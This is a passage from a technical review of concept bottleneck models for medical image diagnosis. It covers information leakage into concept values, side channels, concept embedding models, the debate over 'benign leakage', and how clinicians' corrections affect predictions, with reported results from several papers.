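The head was trained only on true concept values, so it can't learn to use extra information encoded in the probabilities. But the average still depends on those probabilities. The head gives a disease probability of 1 when C is present and 0.5 when C is absent, so a value of 0.4 for C gives an average of 0.70, and a value of 0.1 gives 0.55. If the encoder gave higher values for C to patients with U, the final scores would still rank those patients higher. The experiments with odd and even digits showed that this can happen by accident, even with encoders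 trained without the task.

Lockhart and colleagues average their yes-or-no predictions before the head rather than after it, which gives the head more to learn from.

### Predicting the findings one after another

A hard model can lose accuracy even with a complete list of concepts, because it normally predicts each concept separately. Suppose a breast lesion in an image could be either round or irregular, with a probability of 0.5 for each. If the model draws the two values independently, a quarter of the draws will label the lesion both round and irregular, and another quarter will label it neither.

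Havasi and colleagues solve this with an autoregressive encoder, which predicts the concepts in a fixed order and uses the earlier ones to predict the next:

$$p(c\mid x) = \prod_{k} p(c_k \mid x, c_1,\dots,c_{k-1})$$

If the first draw makes the lesion round, the probability of "irregular" falls to 0. Otherwise it rises to 1, so the impossible combinations no longer occur.

They tested the design on birds and on MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records. The hospital task was to predict an early-warning score from 0 to 15, which reflects how abnormal a patient's vital signs are. The 22 concepts, such as "severe fever", came from rules rather than from clinicians' labels. In the table, "all concepts" is the percentage of cases in which the model got every concept right.

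| | Hospital: all concepts | Hospital: score | Birds: all concepts | Birds: species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent training | 38.7 | 45.9 | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 35.6 | 48.0 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Hard | 38.7 | 46.6 | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0 | 48.5 | 81.4 | 81.7 |

The autoregressive model was about as accurate as the best soft models and got far more of the concepts right. With a λ of 0.01, the soft model identified 82.1% of the birds but almost never got all of a bird's attributes right.

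However, the bird results exaggerate what hard concepts achieve. The soft independent model and the hard model both train their encoders without the species, so leakage can't explain why the soft model got all the concepts right in 48.1% of cases and the hard model in 68.0%. Havasi and colleagues trained the hard model for 150 passes through the data and the soft models for 60, and gave the hard model a more flexible label head. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) reports the reverse ranking, with a jointly trained hard model identifying 67.1% of birds and a soft one 73.0%.

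Some of the autoregressive model's gain on birds may also depend on the shared attribute lists. Once a few attributes narrow down the species, the model can predict the others without using the photograph. On a medical image, it might predict a typical finding instead of the patient's actual one.

Predicting the concepts in order helps when someone corrects one of them. If a radiologist enters "irregular", the model weights each draw by the probability it had given to "irregular" in that draw. Draws with a round lesion get a weight of 0, so "round" changes to "no" as well, even though the model predicted it first. The autoregressive encoder takes more computation than the ordinary hard one. On the hospital data, one pass through the training set took 173 seconds instead of 27.

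None of this adds information missing from the concept list, so Havasi and colleagues add a side channel. It consists of unnamed yes-or-no values, 20 for the hospital data and 100 for the bird data, which the model learns because they help to predict the label. When the researchers trained on only some of the concepts, the side channel made the hard model about as accurate as a leaky soft one. A user can switch off the side channel, in which case a small network estimates the unnamed values from the listed concepts alone, so the prediction uses no other information from the image.

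Comparing predictions with and without the channel gives an estimate of how complete the list is:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{I(Y;C)}{I(Y;C,X)}$$

The score is the fraction of the available information about the label that comes from the true concepts. In the example with C and U, it is 0.311/0.811, or about 0.38.

Havasi and colleagues suggest inspecting the unnamed values and, when one matches a recognisable concept, adding it to the list. This may be difficult in medicine. According to *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis*, concepts found automatically often differ from the evidence doctors use and are hard to interpret.

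### Penalising everything except the concept

Almudévar and colleagues, who traced leakage to the training objective, change that objective. Their minimal concept bottleneck model keeps soft values but adds a penalty for anything a value reveals about the image beyond its own concept. In simplified form, the loss is

$$L = L_Y + \lambda\sum_j L_{C_j} + \gamma\sum_j I(Z_j;X\mid C_j)$$

Here *Z*ⱼ is the encoder's output for concept *j*, and γ is the weight of the penalty. The last term is zero when *Z*ⱼ contains no information about the image beyond what the true concept already provides.

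This term is hard to calculate directly, so training uses an upper bound:

$$I(Z_j;X\mid C_j) \le \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z_j\mid x)\,\|\,q(z_j\mid c_j)\big)\Big]$$

The encoder adds random noise to each value, so each image has a distribution of possible values, *p*. The distribution *q* depends only on the expert's label, so it is the same for every image without the finding. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far *p* differs from *q*. If both are normal distributions with the same spread, and their centres are *d* standard deviations apart, the penalty for that image is *d*²/2.

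In an ordinary soft model, which has no noise, the encoder could encode U by outputting 0.11 instead of 0.10, and the concept loss would barely increase. Adding noise hides a shift that small. Suppose that, among patients without C, the encoder moves those with U 0.4 standard deviations above the shared centre and those without U the same distance below it. The penalty is only 0.08, but the head can distinguish the two groups just 66% of the time. Raising that to 98% requires shifting each group by 2 standard deviations, which increases the penalty to 2.0.

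A developer still has to choose γ. If it is too low, leaking can reduce the model's total loss even with the penalty. If it is high enough to stop the leak, the model in the example is again limited to 75%. Like the leakage scores, the penalty treats the expert's label as the complete truth about the finding. If spiculation is labelled only yes or no, training will push the model to discard information about how spiculated a margin is.

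### Trees that show where leakage enters

Ragkousis and Parbhoo allow some leakage, but only where the listed findings are not enough to make the prediction, and they put it where a reader can see it. Their decision-tree method, described earlier as a way to measure leakage, also produces a working model.

The method first builds a tree that uses only yes-or-no findings. Where the predicted probabilities would separate a group of patients better, it extends that branch with a smaller tree that uses those probabilities. In a demonstration with the handwritten digits 6, 8 and 9, the concepts were the digit's length, thickness and width, and only some of the branches needed extending.

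In the example with C and U, an added branch diagnoses the disease in patients without C when the predicted probability of C is above 0.25. A clinician can see that this rule makes no medical sense, since C is absent either way, and can decide to stop at the first tree, which leaves the diagnosis at 50–50 for these patients.

Before growing the smaller trees, Ragkousis and Parbhoo adjust the probabilities to match how often each concept is present. This makes a rule such as "above 0.25" easier to interpret but doesn't remove leakage. For yes-or-no concepts, the adjustment keeps the values in the same order, so a cut-off can still separate the same groups as before.

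The added branches identify the patients whose diagnosis depends on hidden information, but they don't show what that information is, since U appears nowhere in the tree. The researchers also offer a version for jointly trained models, but the probabilities in those models no longer reflect the encoder's real confidence, so the added rules are harder to understand.

### When a side channel takes over

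A side channel carries information that the concepts leave out, so training puts less pressure on the encoder to leak it into the concept values. But ordinary training doesn't make the head rely on the concepts over the channel. The channel can learn the same findings as the concepts, or the diagnosis itself, and the head can then predict without using the displayed values. This happened in Ali and colleagues' lung-nodule network, where setting every concept to zero changed no diagnosis.

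Zabounidis and colleagues measured the problem in 2023. They trained the head on true concepts and let only the side channel learn from the label. They then tested the finished models after replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones, replacing them with the concepts predicted for another randomly chosen image, or putting random values in the side channel. The table gives the percentage of knee x-rays that each model graded correctly.

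| Model | Unchanged | True findings | Another patient's findings | Random side channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No side channel | 69 | 96 | 39 | – |
| Side channel, no penalty | 72 | 78 | 67 | 46 |
| Side channel, correlation penalty | 72 | 82 | 56 | 57 |
| Side channel, whitening | 71 | 90 | 38 | 56 |
| Side channel, mutual-information penalty | 67 | 94 | 40 | 66 |

Without a penalty, the model hardly used the findings, even though the true findings alone are enough to grade 96% of the knees correctly. Giving it another patient's findings lowered its score by only five points.

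Improved accuracy after correcting concepts is weak evidence that a model relies on them. In the bird experiments, supplying true attributes to a model with an unpenalised side channel raised accuracy from 79% to 93%, but the model was still right 75% of the time when it received another bird's attributes. Havasi and colleagues had found that corrections worked well with their side channel, and took this as evidence that the channel did not encode the label. Their model may have relied on its concepts, since each value in its channel can hold less information, but successful corrections alone can't establish that.

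The three remedies in the table all try to stop the channel from repeating the concepts. Whitening and the correlation penalty remove only linear relationships. Suppose two findings are independent and each occurs in half of all patients. A side-channel value that records whether the two findings agree is uncorrelated with either of them, but still contains information about the pair. A penalty on mutual information covers such cases as well. To estimate it, a helper network learns to predict the side channel from the concepts:

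$$I(C;R) \lesssim \mathbb{E}_{p(c,r)}\big[\log q(r\mid c)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p(c)\,p(r)}\big[\log q(r\mid c)\big]$$

The first term measures how well the helper *q* predicts the side channel *R* from the concepts of the same image, and the second does the same with concepts from a different image. If *q* predicts *R* equally well in both cases, the terms cancel and the penalty is zero.

On the knee x-rays, this penalty restored nearly all of the response to true findings, but accuracy without corrections fell from 72% to 67%. The model with no side channel reached 69%, so the channel did not help with this nearly complete list.

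The penalty was more useful on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, where the only concepts were 20 broad groups such as "fish". Knowing only the true group allows an accuracy of 20%. Side channels raised accuracy to 60% with or without the penalty. When the researchers supplied the true group, accuracy rose to 83% with the penalty and 72% without it.

*Disentangled Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to five datasets, including the knee x-rays. The researchers conclude that the mutual-information penalty restores the model's reliance on its concepts without lowering accuracy. The earlier knee results are a reason to check whether accuracy holds up on each new clinical task.

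*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) questions whether the side channel should be fully independent of the concepts. If a radiologist corrects a margin to "spiculated", signs of cancer that aren't among the listed concepts also become more likely, but an independent side channel keeps its old values. This design therefore learns how the concepts and side channel vary together, and updates the side channel after a correction. For example, if a concept score and a side-channel score each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.5, raising the concept score by 2 raises the side-channel score by 1. The correction then has a fuller effect, but part of that effect passes through values that the clinician can't interpret.

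### Concept embedding models

A concept embedding model (CEM) gives each concept a vector instead of a single number. The additional numbers can carry any information that helps the diagnosis, without a separate channel. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed CEMs for tasks with too few concept labels, where ordinary concept bottleneck models lose accuracy.

For each concept *i*, the model computes two vectors from the image, **c**ᵢ⁺ for "present" and **c**ᵢ⁻ for "absent". A small scoring function, shared by all the concepts, uses both vectors to estimate the probability *p*ᵢ that the concept is present. This probability is what the reader sees. The head receives a mixture of the two vectors:

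$$\mathbf{c}_i = p_i\,\mathbf{c}_i^{+} + (1-p_i)\,\mathbf{c}_i^{-}$$

Suppose a lesion's margin has the vectors (2.0, 0.5) for "not circumscribed" and (−1.0, 1.5) for "circumscribed", and *p* is 0.2. The mixture is 0.2 × (2.0, 0.5) + 0.8 × (−1.0, 1.5) = (−0.4, 1.3). If a radiologist corrects the margin to "not circumscribed", *p* becomes 1 and the head receives (2.0, 0.5).

The two parts train jointly, and the concept loss applies to *p*. Training also simulates corrections to prepare the model for them. Each time the model processes a training image, each predicted probability has a 25% chance of being replaced with the concept's true value. When this happens, the head receives only the vector for the true state, so feedback from the diagnosis improves only that vector. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this RandInt and found that it made later corrections more effective but slightly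 reduced accuracy without corrections.

The architecture leaves a lot of room for other information. Each concept has two vectors of 16 numbers, the size used for the birds, and the concept loss constrains only one weighted sum of these 32 numbers. Both vectors also depend on the whole image. Another lesion with an equally irregular margin could have the "not circumscribed" vector (2.0, 1.5), where the higher second number indicates calcifications. A correction selects this vector but doesn't change it, so the information about calcifications remains.

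On artificial data, CEMs do use this capacity. In one task, each example contains two arrows pointing in random directions, and the model must decide whether the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. The two concepts indicate only which side of a fixed line each arrow is on. Someone who knows only these two concepts can be right at most 75% of the time, but the CEM was right 97.1% of the time. The table compares it with other models, all jointly trained.

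| Accuracy (%) | Hard | Soft | With a side channel | CEM | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows | 48.0 | 48.2 | 96.7 | 97.1 | 97.6 |
| Birds, complete list | 67.1 | 73.0 | 70.7 | 77.1 | 73.4 |
| Celebrities, incomplete list | 24.2 | 25.1 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 26.8 |

The hard and soft models do worse than 75% on the arrows because their linear heads can't represent the best rule. On the celebrity photographs, eight attributes define 256 classes, but the model has labels for only six attributes, so even perfect concept values leave four possible classes.

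With a random 28 of CUB's 112 attributes, the CEM identified 76.8% of the birds, against 77.1% with all of them, while hard and soft models lost accuracy as attributes were removed. The CEM's stable accuracy is weaker evidence of leakage than the arrows, because bird attributes are highly redundant. Parisini and colleagues' head could identify 83.6% of species from the true values of 22 attributes, more than the CEM identified with all 112.

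Stronger concept supervision reduces leakage in ordinary concept bottleneck models, but Parisini and colleagues found that it raises interconcept leakage in CEMs. This is probably because all the vectors come from the same inner layer of the network. As training makes every finding easier to read from that layer, each vector can pick up more of the other findings. The exact scores may be unreliable, since mutual information is hard to estimate for vectors.

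CEMs also tolerate a few wrong corrections better than hard and soft models do. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues present this as protection against human error, and suggest that the vector for the wrong state still carries useful information about the task. It also means that the diagnosis may not depend much on the finding a clinician has just entered. The information left in the vectors can also cause problems when people correct concepts for an image unlike the training data, a weakness of current models that Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues identify in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*.

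Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues accept the extra information because complete concept labels are expensive and rare, and a strict bottleneck loses accuracy without them. They found that the amount of information the vectors carried about the image kept rising during training, which they describe as overcoming the information bottleneck. Their CEM was as accurate as a model with a side channel of the same total size, but the side-channel model's diagnoses hardly responded to corrections. This is a reasonable case for using a CEM as an accurate model that people can adjust, but not for treating its displayed probabilities as a full explanation of the diagnosis. Some researchers go further and argue that certain kinds of leakage are harmless.

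### What each design blocks and needs

Few of these designs have been both applied to clinical images and tested for leakage. The knee x-ray experiments come closest, but their concept list is nearly complete, so they don't show how well a penalised side channel works when important findings are missing from that list.

| Design | What it blocks | What it needs | Tests on clinical images |
|---|---|---|---|
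| Hard concepts, independent training | Differences between values that round to the same answer | A nearly complete concept list | Yes-or-no findings on moles and independent training on knee x-rays, but not as a test of leakage |
| Hard autoregressive concepts with a side channel | The head's use of small differences between probabilities | More computation, and a check that the model still uses its concepts | None known; tested on hospital records |
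| Information-bottleneck penalty | Anything in a value beyond the labelled concept | Detailed, reliable labels and a suitable penalty weight | None known |
| Tree-based head | Leakage outside the marked branches | Enough patients in each branch | None known |
| Side channel without a penalty | Some of the incentive to hide information in concepts | A test with another patient's findings | Knee x-rays and lung nodules; both models largely bypassed the concepts |
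| Side channel with a mutual-information penalty | Most of the overlap between the channel and the concepts | A helper network and a suitable penalty weight | Knee x-rays |
| Concept embedding model | Very little | Some concept labels, but not a complete list | A variant on placenta and breast ultrasound, without a leakage test |

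## Can some leakage be harmless?

Most researchers who write about information leakage want to remove it, but Espinosa Zarlenga disagrees in a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Real concept lists are usually incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts will often be inaccurate. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore wants developers to allow "benign leakage", in which the missing information reaches the label head but stays separate from the concepts, and people can still correct the concepts. In the paper, leakage also includes side channels and the extra capacity of concept embedding models (CEMs).

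The argument assumes that a large loss of accuracy is worse than some loss of interpretability. Espinosa Zarlenga supports this with user studies.

### Sufficiency and localisation

The definition splits what the model stores for each concept *i* into two parts. A correction changes the first part, C̄ᵢ, and leaves the second part, the residual Rᵢ, as it was. *R* stands for all the residuals together, including any side channel. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

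$$\text{Sufficiency:}\quad I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C)$$

$$\text{Localisation:}\quad I(Y;\bar{C}_i\mid R_i,\hat{C}_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i})$$

The subscript −*i* means every concept except *i*. Under sufficiency, someone who knows all the true concepts would learn as much about the diagnosis from the residuals as from the whole image. Under localisation, the part that a correction changes adds as much information about the diagnosis as the true concept would. A model that kept a second copy of a concept in its residuals would fail localisation, because the correctable part would add almost nothing.

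In the example with listed finding C and unlisted finding U, the encoder stored the information about U in the value for C, so correcting that value erased it. If the model had a separate value for U, the correction wouldn't change it and the diagnosis would stay right. Sufficiency would also hold, because the separate value supplies all 0.5 bits that the image adds once C is known.

Localisation fails in this example, even though the model keeps C and U perfectly separate. C is more informative about the diagnosis once U is known, because C decides the diagnosis when U is absent. The correctable part therefore adds 0.5 bits, while the true C alone provides only 0.31. The two sides of the formula would be equal if the label showed which findings were present, as a detailed severity score might, but a yes-or-no diagnosis usually doesn't. A model can therefore fail the formula's test even though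 it meets the requirement the formula was meant to express.

### Training with every concept corrected

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss, the label loss after a correction of every concept:

$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x\mid C:=c)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here *g*(*x* | *C* := *c*) is the encoder's output with the predicted concept values replaced by the true ones. As in independent training, the head learns from true concepts, but it also receives the residuals.

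In the example, this loss can't fall below 0.347 if the residual contains nothing useful, but it can approach 0 if the residual contains U. Hiding U in the value for C doesn't help, because the correction overwrites that value. Leakage therefore lowers this loss only where a correction doesn't overwrite it.

Espinosa Zarlenga proves a link to sufficiency. If the head is flexible enough, the lowest loss it can reach is the uncertainty that remains about the label:

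$$H(Y\mid C,R) = H(Y\mid C) - I(Y;R\mid C)$$

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by raising the second term, which is the information that sufficiency requires. But the proof assumes that corrections already change only the concept part, so it doesn't show that training produces localisation.

For that, Espinosa Zarlenga relies on the hypothesis that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. If the true value of a concept always appears in one place during training, it is simpler for the head to use it there than for the encoder to store another copy elsewhere. An experiment with an ordinary network, trained without a concept loss, gives some support. During training, Espinosa Zarlenga overwrote 22 units of an inner layer with true concept values to compute the new loss. Correcting those units then improved the network's predictions,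 and the units' own values predicted the matching concepts with an average AUROC of 80.8%.

### Twenty-two concepts and 500 unnamed values

The main test used the bird photographs in CUB. The attributes fall into 28 groups, such as wing colour, and Espinosa Zarlenga kept seven at random, leaving 22 concepts. The leaky model had a side channel of 500 unnamed values and was trained with the full-correction loss. The comparison was a soft model trained independently, whose head can't learn to use leaked information.

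| | Leak-free model | Leaky model |
|---|---|---|
| Birds identified | 47.61% | 73.31% |
| Concept AUROC | 93.90% | 93.65% |
| Top five inputs shared with a leak-free model | 4.45 | 4.31 |

The last row compares the label heads. Both are linear, so each has one weight per input for every species. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga took the five inputs with the largest weights in each model and counted how many two models shared. Two leak-free models with different random starting points shared 4.45 on average. The leaky model shared 4.31 with a leak-free one, although it had 522 inputs instead of 22. When the leaky model was trained without the full-correction loss, the overlap was only 2.01.

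The loss also allowed corrections to concepts to improve the leaky model's accuracy, which they had not done without it. After several corrections, the model identified more birds than the leak-free model did with all 22 concepts corrected.

The accuracy gap probably overstates how much the short list reduces accuracy. In the removal experiment by Parisini and colleagues, a linear head given the true values of 22 attributes identified 83.6% of the birds. If the two selections of attributes are similar, the leak-free model lost more accuracy to errors in its predicted concepts than to missing concepts. The experiment shows that 500 unnamed values can make up for both problems, but a better encoder might have closed part of the gap without leakage.

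Espinosa Zarlenga found similar trends on four more sets of concepts and images, none of them medical. One result shows why leaked information should be kept in a side channel. On animal photographs with only 9 of 85 concepts, jointly trained soft models with the new loss were more accurate than the leak-free model before any corrections. These models had no side channel, so corrections overwrote the leaked information and lowered their accuracy.

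### Shortcuts and unfamiliar images

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may make shortcuts easier to learn and corrections less reliable on unfamiliar images, but the paper doesn't try to answer these concerns.

Shortcuts are hard to set aside because the sufficiency condition does not distinguish them from real findings. If one hospital's measurement marks appear mainly on suspicious lesions, as in the earlier example, the marks add information about the diagnosis, so the residuals meet the condition only if they contain that information too. A model that ignored the marks would score worse on sufficiency, although it would be safer to use at another hospital.

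The concern about unfamiliar images comes from earlier work on "leakage poisoning" by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues. They added random noise to bird photographs and then corrected every concept. An ordinary concept bottleneck model was then as accurate on noisy photographs as on clean ones, because each correction replaces a predicted value with a constant. A CEM remained much less accurate on the noisy ones, because its vectors still came from the noisy image. They give the example of an x-ray that is noisy but still readable, where a radiologist's corrections ought to be especially useful but the leaked information can stop them from working.

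Their remedy, MixCEM, represents each concept by a fixed vector plus an image-dependent vector. It multiplies the second vector by 1 − *H*(*p*), where *H*(*p*) is the entropy of the predicted probability in bits. About half of that vector remains at a probability of 0.9, and none at 0.5. The model therefore uses less leaked information when its prediction of a concept is uncertain, as it tends to be on unfamiliar images. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe a trade-off between making up for missing concepts and remaining correctable on such images.

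### How a true value can make a prediction worse

In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, showed that the two conditions for benign leakage don't make corrections safe. They define the intervention harm of correcting a set of concepts *S* as

$$\eta(S) = R_S - R_\varnothing$$

where *R*_S is the average prediction loss after the correction and *R*_∅ is the average loss without any correction. The side channel keeps its old values. A positive result means that true concept values made the predictions worse on average.

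They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost holds. In their example, a severity score equals C + 10U, where C is a listed finding and U is an unlisted one. Each is independently present (1) in half of all patients and absent (0) in the rest. The encoder gets C wrong in a random 1% of patients.

The side channel stores 1 if U differs from the predicted value of C and 0 if they are the same. The head can recover U by comparing the side channel with the predicted C, even when that prediction is wrong, because the side channel depends on the same wrong value. But correcting C changes only one of the two values that the head compares. The table shows a patient who has both findings, but for whom the encoder missed C.

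| | Value for C | Side channel | U recovered by the head | Predicted severity | True severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| After the correction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 |

The correction fixes C but makes the head get U wrong, and the squared error for this patient rises from 1 to 100. Averaged over all patients, it rises from 0.01 to 1, so the harm is 0.99. If *p* is the encoder's error rate and *b* is the weight of U in the score, the harm is

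$$\eta = b^2 p - p = (b^2-1)\,p$$

Localisation holds exactly, because the predicted C and the true C both add 1 bit. Sufficiency almost holds, because the side channel is only 0.08 bits short of 1. With an error rate of 0.1% and a weight of 100, the shortfall drops to 0.01 bits while the harm grows to about 10.

The theorem contradicts Espinosa Zarlenga's position paper less than it may seem to, because the paper had already acknowledged that benign leakage alone doesn't make a model correctable and that the head matters too. The example also isn't evidence against the full-correction loss, which is 1 for this model and would be 0 if the side channel stored U directly. Training with that loss would therefore favour the safer design.

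"Arbitrarily large" also refers to the size of the errors, not their number. The same 1% of patients get a wrong score before and after the correction. The squared error has a limit on a scale with a fixed maximum, such as an arthritis grade, but an error of 10 points instead of 1 could still change a patient's treatment.

The example also depends on the side channel staying the same after a correction. The model in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* instead updates the side channel, and it is trained with a version of the full-correction loss.

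### Correcting a few concepts at a time

The full-correction loss considers only the case in which someone corrects every concept. A clinician will more often check one or two findings and leave the rest. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each step that makes a prediction worse:

$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\ \ell_{S\cup\{i\}}-\ell_S\big)\Big]$$

Here ℓ_S is the label loss for one image after the concepts in *S* are corrected, and *i* is the next concept to correct. The penalty is zero if correcting *i* lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. Training samples these corrections at random and adjusts the side channel and the head, but the penalty can't directly change the concept predictions. The researchers call it a monotonic loss because it is meant to make the prediction loss fall, or at least not rise, with every correction.

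They tested it on CUB with 80 lists of 50 attributes and a side channel of 32 values. For each list, they trained three models, then corrected the concepts one at a time in the same 512 random orders. The table shows averages.

| | Neither added loss | Full-correction loss | Full-correction loss and monotonic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm after correcting all concepts | 0.0198 | −0.0019 | – |
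| Orders that pass through a harmful state | – | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Largest harm from a partial correction | – | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Birds identified before any correction | 77.94% | 78.21% | 78.11% |
| Concept error (mean squared) | 0.1410 | 0.1558 | 0.1461 |

With the full-correction loss, correcting every concept no longer caused harm, but correcting only some of them still did in most orders of correction. Harm was also greater for concept lists that left more of the label unexplained, which are the lists for which leakage is supposed to be most useful.

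The 91.2% figure makes the harm sound worse than it is, because it counts an order as harmful if the average loss rises more than 0.00000001 above its starting value at any point before the last correction. The largest partial harm averaged 0.0054, which is equivalent to the typical probability of the correct species falling from, say, 0.500 to 0.497. These are averages over all the test birds, so the loss for individual birds could rise much more.

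Some of the harmful states are also unlikely in practice. Correcting attributes one at a time can briefly give a bird two main wing colours, and Verghese and colleagues acknowledge that such implausible combinations may cause some of the harm. Espinosa Zarlenga corrected all the attributes in a group together, which is closer to what a radiologist does when choosing one shape from a form. Verghese and colleagues also gave the full-correction loss a weight of 1, while Espinosa Zarlenga mostly used 5 or 10. A higher weight might have reduced the harm, although partial harm persisted on artificial data, where Verghese and colleagues tried weights of up to 1,000.

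The added losses also have drawbacks. The full-correction loss made the concept predictions worse, and the monotonic penalty only partly reversed this. Lai and colleagues later also found that the penalty reduced harm, but that it lowered the probability of the correct species even before any correction.

### Do similar weights mean similar reasoning?

The strongest evidence that a leaky model can use concepts as a leak-free one does is an overlap of 4.31 between their five most heavily weighted inputs. Espinosa Zarlenga warns in the introduction against treating attention weights, which some networks use to combine information, as explanations. Weights in a linear head are easier to interpret because the head only multiplies and adds, but the five largest may account for little of the total.

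Suppose a head gives five concepts a weight of 2 each and 500 unnamed values a weight of 0.1 each. If every input equals 1, the concepts contribute 10 to the score and the unnamed values contribute 50. Most of the score then comes from the side channel, even though the five largest weights all belong to concepts and the overlap with a leak-free model could be perfect.

A more direct test is to switch off the side channel and see whether the prediction changes. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, replace the side channel's values with ones that don't depend on the image. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of cases where the prediction stays the same. They tested several designs on celebrity photographs and on sums of handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on the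 digits, where the concepts are enough to work out the answer.

Debot and Marra then penalised the difference between predictions with and without the side channel. In a linear head that predicted whether a celebrity was young, this moved much of the weight from unnamed values to concepts such as grey hair. The best model had an accuracy of 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it, so the original model had relied on its side channel far more than this accuracy required.

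Espinosa Zarlenga doesn't report such a test for the bird model, but the accuracy figures suggest that the side channel determines many of its answers. The leaky model must have correctly identified at least 49% of the birds that the leak-free model got wrong. Debot and Marra also point out that a model can respond well to corrections while a lot of task information remains in the side channel.

Their score is also relevant to Espinosa Zarlenga's complaint that most interpretability objections to leakage are unfalsifiable because critics don't define interpretability. If we define an interpretable prediction as one that stays the same when the side channel is removed, the objection is easy to test, and a leaky model can fail the test.

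### What can a clinician do with a partial explanation?

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a leak-free model with an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain its predictions either. The first point is reasonable, since doctors can't always put everything they notice into words, but the second rests on a confusion between explaining the model's output and explaining the patient's condition.

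In the example with C and U, a leak-free model gives a patient without C a disease probability of 50%. The clinician can explain that output completely from the display, because C is absent and half of such patients have the disease. The clinician can also see from the 50% that it's still uncertain whether this patient is ill, and can order another test.

A leaky model with a separate value for U would correctly diagnose the disease in a patient who has only U. But the clinician would see a confident diagnosis next to a single finding, C, whose absence counts against it. Correcting C wouldn't help, because its value is already right. Rejecting the diagnosis would be wrong in this case but might be right if the side channel had picked up a measurement mark instead of U, and the display would look the same either way.

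Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be benign, but argue that developers first need to know where the extra information comes from and whether the concept scores depend on visible evidence. They tested a CEM by blurring the part of a bird that a concept describes. The concept's score fell by only 0.034 on average, but the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. The concept scores would therefore have given a user little indication of why the prediction changed.

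A partial explanation may be enough if the model has proved accurate at other hospitals and the clinician treats it as a second opinion. It is not enough for the kind of oversight that Banerji and colleagues describe, in which a team checks a recommendation by examining the findings behind it. A developer could show the gap by displaying the prediction with and without the side channel. For a patient with only U, the display might show a disease probability of 50% from the listed findings and 98% from the full model. The clinician still wouldn't know what the model had detected, but would know that the diagnosis depended on something outside the listed findings.

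## Does a clinician's correction improve the diagnosis?

In most clinical tests, replacing a model's predicted findings with an expert's has improved diagnosis on average, though some patients' predictions get worse. The result depends heavily on how strongly the model responds to the correction. The corrections in these tests came from labels that experts had recorded earlier, not from clinicians using the model.

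### Corrections from stored labels

Koh and colleagues simulated corrections on knee x-rays with a program that replaced the predicted value of a finding with the recorded one. Correcting two of the ten findings reduced the root mean square error in the arthritis grade (scored 0 to 3) from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The program corrected findings in a fixed order, chosen using separate data.

Most of the recorded values came from a single radiologist. Koh and colleagues took this as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, but said that only careful studies with people could show this. They also found that corrections helped a linear label head less than a three-layer network, although the two were about equally accurate beforehand. This is a drawback because linear heads are the easiest to interpret, and they couldn't explain the difference.

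Corrections were almost guaranteed to improve the predicted grade somewhat, because radiologists use these same findings to assign it. Given the true values of all ten findings and no image, Margeloiu and colleagues' predictor had an error of 0.16. A radiologist who scored all ten would hardly need the encoder, so the improvement from correcting only two is the more useful result.

Marcinkevičs and colleagues extended correction to models that diagnose appendicitis from several ultrasound images per patient. Their data covered 579 children and 1,709 images, about three per child. One advantage they claim is that clinicians can use the model without annotating images, but each correction brings back a little of that work. Their main result, an AUROC of 0.80, measures how well the model diagnoses, not how much corrections help.

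For breast ultrasound, Bunnell and colleagues took corrections from the stored annotations of one radiologist with eight years' experience, who did not know which women had cancer. A program changed only the findings that the model had got wrong, setting the probability of the right answer to either 0.51 or 0.99. The table gives the AUROC for cancer.

| Label head | No correction | Corrected to 0.51 | Corrected to 0.99 |
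|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.863 | 0.885 | 0.839 |
| Non-linear | 0.865 | 0.875 | 0.823 |
| Non-linear, with a side channel | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.851 |

The small corrections helped both models without a side channel but had no effect on the model with one. Bunnell and colleagues suggest that this model's head uses the channel instead of the findings. The large corrections made all three models worse.

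The best improvement, from 0.863 to 0.885, is modest, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two figures overlap widely. The paper's abstract gives it as 0.876 to 0.885, but 0.876 matches the result for a different model, the ordinary network without concepts, under a stricter test of whether it had located the lesion.

### How far should a correction move the diagnosis?

Bunnell and colleagues' two methods applied the same judgements to the same findings, so only the size of the change can explain why one improved the diagnosis and the other made it worse. Leakage is an unlikely explanation because both methods overwrote the predicted value, which would have erased any information hidden in it. Bunnell and colleagues point out that the head had learned from the encoder's soft predictions, so values as extreme as 0.99 may have been unlike most of its training data.

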